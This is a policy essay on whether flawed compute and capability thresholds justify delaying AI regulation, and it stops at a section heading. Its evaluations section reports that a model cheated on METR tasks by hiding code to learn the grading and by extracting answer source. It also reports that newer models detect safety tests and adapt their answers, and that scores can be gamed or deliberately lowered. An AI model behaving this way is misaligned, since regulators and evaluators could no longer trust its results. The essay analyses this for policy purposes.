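# Are imperfect capability thresholds a valid reason to delay AI regulation?

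## What is a capability threshold, and how can it be wrong?

A capability threshold is a line, in a law or a policy, meant to separate AI models that could cause serious harm from the rest. Developers of models above the line face tests, duties or prohibitions that other developers don't. The European Union has one in force under its AI Act of 2024. President Biden set another by executive order in 2023, which President Trump later revoked. Both are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which even defenders of the measure concede is only a rough measure of danger.

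Some people conclude from the flaws in capability thresholds that regulation should wait for better criteria. Others would accept a poor threshold because they think speed matters, and others see no reason why its flaws should count against oversight at all.

### Why legislators need a line

Anyone drafting a law on advanced AI has to decide whom it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can obey or enforce a rule about "frontier models" (the most advanced ones) without some way to tell whether a given model is one. If the scope is vague, cautious companies do more than the legislature wanted, while others unintentionally do too little and are penalized.

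A capability evaluation tests what a trained model can do, for example in cyberattack or biology. Regulators can't rely on evaluation results alone to decide which models to regulate, because some duties, such as protecting a model from theft during training, have to start before there is a trained model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, uses the term "determination time" for the moment when a quantity first becomes measurable. Developers can estimate before training how much computing a model will need, but evaluation results come after training, and evidence of effects on the public comes only after release.

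So legislators use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters but is hard to measure. They usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed would correspond to operations per second, which describes the chips rather than the model. A capability threshold that uses training compute as its proxy is called a compute threshold. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, and Biden's order used 10^26.

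Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built on a proxy for a proxy can easily fail to serve their purpose. There is also no settled way to count compute. Most published estimates include only the final run of "pre-training", in which a model learns from a very large amount of general data, while the AI Act also counts later refinement and producing artificial training data.

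Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which a developer gets more scrutiny if a quantity of interest, such as training compute, exceeds a value, such as 10^26 FLOP. Legislators must choose both the quantity and the value, and a criticism of one choice often doesn't apply to the other. Under entity-based regulation, the quantity is a feature of the company rather than the model, such as its spending on AI. American banking law works this way, with closer supervision for banks that hold $250 billion or more in assets.

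### Filters, triggers and caps

Thresholds also differ in what happens to models above them. An initial filter only selects which developers are examined further. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as a first screen of this kind, one that takes little effort to apply. A trigger imposes duties directly. Under the AI Act, for example, developers whose models pass the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A cap forbids training or using models above the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes proposals for a top tier in which only, for instance, a multinational safety consortium could build models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "pause button", also relies on compute thresholds, which it calls a "pragmatic,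 albeit indirect" proxy for risk.

One bill can combine several of these. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposed US law, would have required registration and benchmark tests for lower-compute models, and a safety plan and a permit for higher-compute models.

When a harmless model lands above a capability threshold, the size of the loss depends on what the threshold triggers. If it triggers an examination, the developer pays for one, say $1 million, and goes on as before. If it triggers a ban, the model is never built, and its users lose whatever it would have been worth to them, say $200 million. These figures are invented, but the difference between them shows why a threshold too crude for a ban may still be good enough for deciding which models to examine.

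Missing a dangerous model can do as much harm at a filter as at a cap, because the model also escapes every test and duty that the filter would have triggered. It therefore makes sense to set filters low and caps high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* similarly recommends matching the threshold to the burden it imposes, and considering a lower one as a safety buffer, since developers can improve a model considerably after its main training.

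### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold is over-inclusive if it covers models or companies that pose little danger, and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. Both terms are common in legal theory, and the philosopher Frederick Schauer built an account of rules around them.

According to Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), every rule has a background justification, which is the goal it exists to serve, and pursues that goal through a generalisation that is easier to apply. Schauer gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive. Legislators pass this rule knowing that it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets plenty of reckless adults onto it.

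A law that states only its goal can be too vague to apply consistently. Schauer's later book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) describes how Montana abolished its fixed speed limits and required only that driving be "reasonable and prudent". Drivers, police officers and judges disagreed about what that meant, enforcement varied widely, and the state's supreme court struck the rule down as too vague. Biden's executive order had a similar problem. Its main definition covered models with high performance at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security". No developer could check with certainty whether a model met that definition, so the order added the 10^26 figure as a placeholder until officials wrote something better.

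Any general rule will therefore be somewhat over- and under-inclusive. Judith Wagner DeCew, in a review of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), notes that he does not regard such rules as defective; when a case fits badly, the question is whether to keep the rule or revise it. This somewhat weakens the complaint that compute thresholds produce errors, but it does not justify any particular threshold. A minimum shoe size for drivers would also be over- and under-inclusive, and it would be a bad rule. A threshold should be judged by how many errors it produces, what kind they are, and how serious they are.

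A hypothetical set of ten models illustrates both errors. In this example, we know for certain which models are dangerous, and the legislature has set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Description | Dangerous? | Covered? | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 × 10^23 | Small chatbot | No | No | None |
| B | 4 × 10^23 | Designs biological sequences | Yes | No | Under-inclusion |
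| C | 3 × 10^24 | Coding assistant | No | No | None |
| D | 6 × 10^24 | Compact model, skilled at cyberattack | Yes | No | Under-inclusion |
| E | 8 × 10^24 | Translation model | No | No | None |
| F | 1.5 × 10^25 | General chatbot | No | Yes | Over-inclusion |
| G | 3 × 10^25 | Video generator | No | Yes | Over-inclusion |
| H | 9 × 10^25 | Advanced general model | Yes | Yes | None |
| I | 2 × 10^26 | Advanced general model | Yes | Yes | None |
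| J | 5 × 10^26 | Advanced general model | Yes | Yes | None |

The line sorts six of the ten models correctly. If the legislature raises it to 10^26, it correctly exempts F and G but wrongly exempts H. If it lowers the line to 3 × 10^23, it covers every dangerous model along with four harmless ones. The fewest errors come at around 5 × 10^25, where only B and D are misclassified. No single line sorts all ten correctly, because B is dangerous but took less compute than four of the harmless models. A second line can help. Biden's order set a separate one, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which would have covered B.

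The two errors also differ in how easily officials can correct them. Schauer observes that it seems to take less authority to let a guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" sign than to use the sign to keep out bears and pigs, though he cautions that this depends on whether one thinks wrongful use of official power is worse than wrongful inaction. Similarly, a regulator who has examined F can exempt it without much controversy, but to regulate D, the regulator will probably need a power that the legislature has already written into the law. The AI Act includes such a power, allowing the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

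### Lines that go stale

A threshold can be sound when it is set and become wrong later without being changed. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in certain federal civil cases where more than twenty dollars is at stake. As *Thinking Like a Lawyer* points out, that was a substantial sum in 1791, and the figure has not changed since.

Compute thresholds become outdated much faster, and in two directions at once. Training runs keep growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train the most advanced systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, developers pass a threshold set at ten times the compute of their largest model in about twenty months. Once ordinary developers follow, the threshold covers models that nobody fears any longer. Only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, while *The Role of Compute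 Thresholds* counts over 200. For this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems.

Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research estimating that this progress is equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match model H with a sixteenth of the compute, about 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and stay under the 10^25 threshold. Raising the threshold to exempt harmless models would then also exempt more of the dangerous ones.

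Legislators tried to guard against opposite errors in two versions of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. As *Legal Considerations* recounts, the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and also any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have kept the definition from becoming under-inclusive. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models above 10^26 FLOP whose training compute cost more than $100 million, which would have kept the definition from becoming over-inclusive as computing got cheaper.

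The general remedy is an update power, the legal authority to change a threshold without passing a new statute. The European Commission has one for the 10^25 figure. But being able to change only the number may not be enough. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers caught up, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*.

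Compute thresholds may be heading the same way. Developers can now improve performance by using more inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a user, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes obligations based on it. Changing the training-compute limit would not fix this, so Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as its value.

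### What an objection to a threshold establishes

People who criticize a compute threshold may mean that the threshold is bad, that the bill containing it is bad, or that regulation should wait. These three claims need different evidence, but people debating AI law often shift from one to another.

A threshold is bad if it sorts models poorly. We can support that claim by counting and weighing the threshold's errors, as with the ten models, or by finding a line that sorts them better. Most of the expert dispute is about how well thresholds sort models. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds researchers split between those who favour well-designed compute thresholds, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside closer measures of risk. When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft of their report,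 everyone who commented on compute thresholds acknowledged significant flaws. Some still called the thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly.

Whether a bill is bad also depends on what happens to models above the threshold, whether officials can add or exempt models, and who can change the number. A bill with a crude threshold can still be good if the threshold only selects which models get a competent examination, and useless or ruinous duties can make a bill terrible however good its threshold is. Even a bad bill is primarily a reason to write a different one, which a legislature can do in the same session.

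The case for waiting has to compare acting now with acting later, including what happens in between. A legislature that waits because its line misplaces B, D, F and G also leaves H, I and J uncovered in the meantime. It can't justify the delay just by saying that any criterion will be imperfect, since next year's will be too. Critics need a further premise, perhaps that a much better criterion is close or that little harm will happen before it arrives. Or they can appeal to lock-in, the tendency of an early rule to stay in force and block a better one. The Constitution's twenty-dollar figure has stood for more than two centuries, and if a compute threshold were likely to last anywhere near as long, a better one might be worth a year's delay.

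## How well does training compute pick out dangerous models?

Two papers from mid-2024 take opposing views. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as the most suitable measure then available for choosing which models regulators should examine. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail. Both papers came out before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of their claims are now out of date, and the rest can be tested against later evidence.

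### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, begin with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute have lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts data. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, partly because people rely on them more.

A compute figure is also available before training starts and easy to work out. One Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a developer would need roughly 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week. If the developer rents the chips, the cloud provider can confirm the total without seeing the model or its data.

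A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They acknowledge assuming low rental rates, and the figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. Few startups or university labs spend that much on one model.

They also think compute is hard to game. Using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model, whereas a developer may be able to get a low score on a capability evaluation by training the model to do badly on it.

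However, they call compute "a very crude proxy" because the links from compute to loss, capability and risk are all loose, and they would use it only as an initial filter. A company whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions could apply immediately, as long as the company can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

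Heim and Koessler think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. A biased hiring tool or a model that infringes copyright does harm regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

One practical advantage of using training compute is that outsiders could check developers' figures, but this has turned out weaker than hoped. No government has set up a way to check them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on what developers tell them. Cloud providers keep billing records of which chips a customer used and for how long, and in tests software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested that software against a customer who is trying to hide a training run. A single provider's records also miss work that a company does on its own chips or splits between several providers.

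### Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that compute is only one of several things that make a model capable. Developers can get the same performance with less compute by cleaning their data, refining the model after its main training, or inventing a better architecture.

Her main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score for a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

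These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look against using compute to identify dangerous models, because they are based on model size. Training compute depends roughly on the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a model a tenth the size of another takes about as much compute if it trains on ten times as much data. A small model that beats a large one may not have used less compute.

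In later data, compute and capability are also more closely linked than her examples suggest. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test results from 179 models into one capability scale. They found that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. They also found that some companies' models are better at code and others at images, which a single scale can't capture. Still, the rule that more compute makes a model more capable has held up well for models built with similar methods.

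Hooker also objects to where governments set the threshold and how they count compute. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict when a particular skill will appear, so nobody could say which dangers begin at either figure. The rules were also unclear about how to count compute for a system that combines several models. A single threshold may penalize developers whose models serve many languages, since each added language takes more compute.

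Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, also warns that regulators have few technical staff and may neglect harms from models already in use if those staff spend their time on the largest models.

Hooker still supports government oversight of models. She wants governments to state which risks they are worried about, define FLOP more precisely and stop using compute as the only measure. Instead of a fixed compute threshold, she suggests ranking each year's models on an index of several measures and auditing the top 5 to 10 percent. That would guarantee some audits every year, but a fixed share could mean too many audits when the models are harmless and too few when many are dangerous.

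Many of her objections do little to weaken the case for using compute as an initial filter. For example, she points out that two models can use the same amount of compute but differ greatly in risk because only one has had safety training. A filter would select both for examination, which would then tell them apart. A harmless multilingual model would also pass the examination. But a filter would miss dangerous models below the threshold, so its value depends largely on how many there are and how quickly their number grows.

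### How fast capabilities slip below the line

Ho and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind estimated how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They write capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the benefit of adding more compute, and b is the quality of the methods.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. They also found that the best models improved each year by 0.297 units more than extra compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is loose because each generation supplied only four models, and the factor could be anywhere from 1, meaning no progress, to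 50, depending on which generation they used.

A 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gives an older, slower figure, a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much faster one. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the smallest amount of compute that reaches each level of capability has fallen. The median estimate is a factor of 16 a year. The 60 in the title is an average that depends on the weights the author chose for each level. The author forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

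Suppose a model with a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a developer will need 10^26 / r^2 FLOP in two years.

| Yearly factor | Source of the estimate | Compute needed in two years (FLOP) | Time until 10^25 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
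| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3.9 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the slowest rate, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations still barely covers a model with the capability after two years. At a factor of 6, a developer could reach the capability with less than a third of that compute. At a factor of 60, even the separate threshold of 10^23 that Biden's order set for biological models would be too high to cover it.

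The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between them. With MIRI's interval of 2 to 200, the compute needed after two years could be anything from 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the estimates are poor because companies often don't disclose their training compute and tests become too easy within a year or two, which leaves few models to compare over time. Some comparisons give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute, and a year at that rate would give a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. The article guesses that the yearly factor is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and acknowledges that this guess might change from day to day.

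The faster rates may overstate the danger, partly because developers can tune models to do well on tests without making them equally useful elsewhere. Some improvements also work much better at large scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds more widely, developers with little compute gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

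A capability can also become less dangerous while the compute needed to train it falls. Heim and Koessler point out that defenders improve too, so a regulator may not have to lower the compute threshold as fast as efficiency rises. If software companies use AI to find and fix their own flaws first, the break-in capability in the example may be much less useful to an attacker in two years. Whether defenders will keep up is hard to predict, and they may well do better in cybersecurity than in biology.

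### Distillation and compute after training

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. If a developer could do as well with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP, the smaller model would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold.

When a small model is distilled from a larger one, published compute figures usually count only the small model's training. Even the AI Act's broader count doesn't explicitly include the compute used to train the larger model. But someone has to train the larger model first. Distillation reproduces an existing capability with less compute and generally can't make the copy more capable than its source, so a regulator who has examined the source will have some idea of what the copy can do.

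Work done on a model after pre-training, the main stage of training, is a bigger problem for compute thresholds, and Heim and Koessler's paper is badly out of date on this point. They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They wrote that later refinement usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case that they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They accepted that refinement could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they didn't expect it to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more. Hooker cited a similar range but concluded that thresholds ignore some of the most important gains.

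Reasoning models have largely proved her right. Developers make them by training a model extensively to solve problems after its initial training, and the models then use more computing for each answer. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

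GPT-5 is the clearest case. Researchers at Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. With k at 0.168, a gap of 0.56 would normally take about 28 times as much compute (e^(0.56/0.168)). The highest value of k gives about 16 times as much, and the lowest about 106. GPT-5 seems to have made a jump of the size that Heim and Koessler thought unlikely.

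Refinement after pre-training may not explain the whole jump, because OpenAI also had several more months to improve its data and methods. Companies publish too little about their later training for outsiders to separate the causes. Still, a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by training compute would have put these two in the wrong order.

Users can also add capability after the developer has finished the model. Hooker gives the example of models that accept whole books as input. A user could give such a model specialist biological data that was not used in training, without changing its training compute.

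### Small and specialized models

Some dangerous models may need little compute to train. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for a single biological task, such as predicting protein structures, use about a hundredth as much compute as general models. Data quality matters more to their performance, and researchers know much less about how they improve with scale. Heim and Koessler therefore aren't sure that compute thresholds make sense for these tools.

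Biden's separate threshold for biological models shows how hard it is to pick out dangerous models by training compute. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded the threshold of 10^23 operations by a factor of about six but did not seem much riskier than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica, a general science model that can work with biological sequences, would probably not have counted as biological.

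*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looks at more everyday crimes. Prateek Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, collected test scores for over 5,000 open models, which anyone can download, and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then took real cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images, broke each into the text, sound and pictures the culprits would have needed, and measured how much computing small AI models would need to produce them. He ran many simulations to allow for uncertainty about the details. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware.

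Puri didn't run a campaign on real people, and he concedes that nobody has fully proven that models this small are good enough. But he cites some evidence that they are. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

Puri also tested whether lowering the limits would help. He measured the computing used in ordinary projects, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, filtering spam and recognizing objects for self-driving cars. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

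His measurements cover the computing needed to carry out a campaign or a project, so they are most relevant to controls over who can use powerful chips. They don't show where a legislature should set a training threshold. But a lower training threshold would have much the same problem, because universities and businesses also build and adapt small models, and a rule based on compute can't distinguish theirs from a fraudster's. The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds are also mainly meant for catastrophic harms, not fraud and disinformation. Police can pursue a fraudster without knowing how much compute went into training the model. The biological tools are the more serious gap, since a single use of one could do enormous harm.

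### Does compute find the frontier developers?

Training compute mostly succeeds in picking out dangerous models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported passing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. No developer had reported passing 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold covered a handful of rich companies at or near the frontier and almost no one else, as its defenders intended.

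More efficient methods don't necessarily change which companies these are. The developers with the most compute can use the new methods too, and may be the only ones able to invent some of them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test.

The GPT-5 case matters little here because a regulator can tell that a company is worth watching without ranking its models correctly, and OpenAI had probably crossed the EU's line with GPT-4. It is harder to identify a company that reaches the frontier with less training compute, as DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to do when it caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. A threshold set close to what the leaders use could miss such a company, which is a reason to set it well below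 that level.

### Does compute find every dangerous model?

Training compute does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones well at any threshold. A threshold low enough to include specialized biological tools and small general models would also cover a large amount of ordinary research and business. A higher threshold would miss those tools and small models, along with the distilled and more efficient models that will later match today's frontier.

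A compute threshold is much better at catching a dangerous general capability when it first appears. The first model with that capability will usually come from a company with a lot of compute, and examining it can show the regulator what to expect from smaller models. Based on the estimates in the table, this warning might come seven months to two years before a developer could build an equally capable model below the EU's threshold. There may be no such warning for specialized biological tools, because the first dangerous one could already be below the threshold.

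## Is a better criterion available, or likely soon?

A legislature that delays a bill because of its compute threshold is counting on a better criterion becoming available. Bommasani and colleagues group the candidates by whether they measure the developer, the resources used to build a model, the model itself or its impact on the public. Training compute belongs to the second group, and laws outside AI already use criteria like the other three. American workplace rules partly exempt businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records, product safety law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and the EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

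A legislature can choose between the families by asking how early each quantity becomes known, how well anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. The last question matters because a law may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues think this happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

| Criterion | When it becomes known | How well anyone can measure it | Whether outsiders can check it |
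| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer: staff or total revenue | Before training | Well | Yes, from company records |
| Developer: spending on AI research | Before training, from budgets | Fairly well, if the law defines AI research clearly | Yes, with access to the accounts |
| Cost: training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly well, with disputes about what to count | Partly, through cloud providers |
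| Model: capability evaluations | After training | Poorly for the most capable models | Yes, with access to the model |
| Impact: number and type of users | After release | Well for online services, poorly for open models | Partly |

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to start from the purpose of the law and then consider these practical points. A law meant to spare startups can use company size, and one meant to prevent misuse of a particular capability can use tests of that capability. The number of users suits a law about society's dependence on AI, but it is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, since someone planning a biological attack needs only one copy of a model. Capability evaluations are the obvious candidate for finding dangerous models.

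### What capability evaluations measure

The best-known capability evaluation comes from METR, a nonprofit. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks so it can time them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon usually needs much less than two hours to do such a task.

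METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time at tasks a quarter as long as h. If β is 2, it does so at tasks half as long.

A law based on time horizons would therefore have to specify a task length, a success rate, and the curve used to estimate the horizon. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

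A model's horizon in one field is also a poor guide to its horizon in another. According to METR (2026), horizons for visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A regulator can't infer from a model's programming score whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, so a law that relied on evaluations would need a separate test for each danger.

### Cheating and the 16-hour ceiling

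In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out how METR would grade the final one. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the attempts that involved cheating.

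| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Covered by a 40-hour line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The 40-hour line is hypothetical, but a real law would face the same problem. It could prescribe one scoring method, though each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure ignores the skill involved, and a model that finds a hole in a testing system may well find one elsewhere. Counting it as success credits the model with long projects it never did. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data for several of its most informative tasks.

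METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A regulator could reach a sensible judgment the same way, but a developer could not tell beforehand from the law whether its model would cross the threshold.

Apart from the problem of cheating, METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate h, it needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. It had enlarged the set only that January, from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR,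 2026). By 8 May, it was warning that the set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

This ceiling matters more for laws with high thresholds. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and for GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual scoring both start at 5 hours, so a regulator could have been fairly sure that both models exceeded a four-hour threshold but couldn't have known whether either exceeded a 20-hour one. Evaluations of this quality are good enough for an initial filter, which should be low anyway, but not for a cap meant to stop only the most dangerous models.

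### Whether test results can be trusted

METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of them contrived and objects that METR estimates how long they take humans from a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models do much worse on real research tasks. The length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

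If Naam is right, a threshold that looks strict would cover models that are less capable than their scores suggest. The size of this gap probably depends on the type of danger. Automatic marking favours tasks with a clear right answer, and breaking into a computer is closer to such a task than most office work, because the attacker can tell whether it worked. METR's results may therefore be a better guide to cyberattacks than to research.

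Developers could also influence their scores. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models stood in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company could train on similar problems and raise its score, perhaps without meaning to. If a law imposed duties above a certain score, companies would instead have an incentive to score low, and doing badly on a few tasks would be enough to lower the result.

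A model that detects a test may also distort the result by giving the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as it would in daily use. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its test environment. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Testers can make detection harder by using realistic data and tools, since inconsistencies can reveal the test.

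These problems make a low score weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into a well-defended test system has the skill to do so. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have recognized the test, or its developer may have trained it to fail. A high score should therefore be enough to bring a model under a law, but a low score should exempt it only if other evidence supports this, such as how the model behaves when the developer's own staff use it.

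### Who gets to run the tests

Outsiders can check evaluation results more directly than compute figures, by running the tests again, but they need the developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with developers, who frequently gave it versions with fewer safeguards. The White House settled on a framework for testing models' hacking abilities that August, but it is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

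Companies can withdraw from voluntary testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. OpenAI also reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

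There are also few people to do the testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) estimates that specialist organizations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Most of these organizations work under confidential contracts and may feel pressure to soften their findings so that developers keep giving them access. A single METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR's tracker listed no result for several major models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

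More money and a legal right of access would do much to solve these problems. A legislature can provide both without waiting for better science.

### When a developer can't rule out danger

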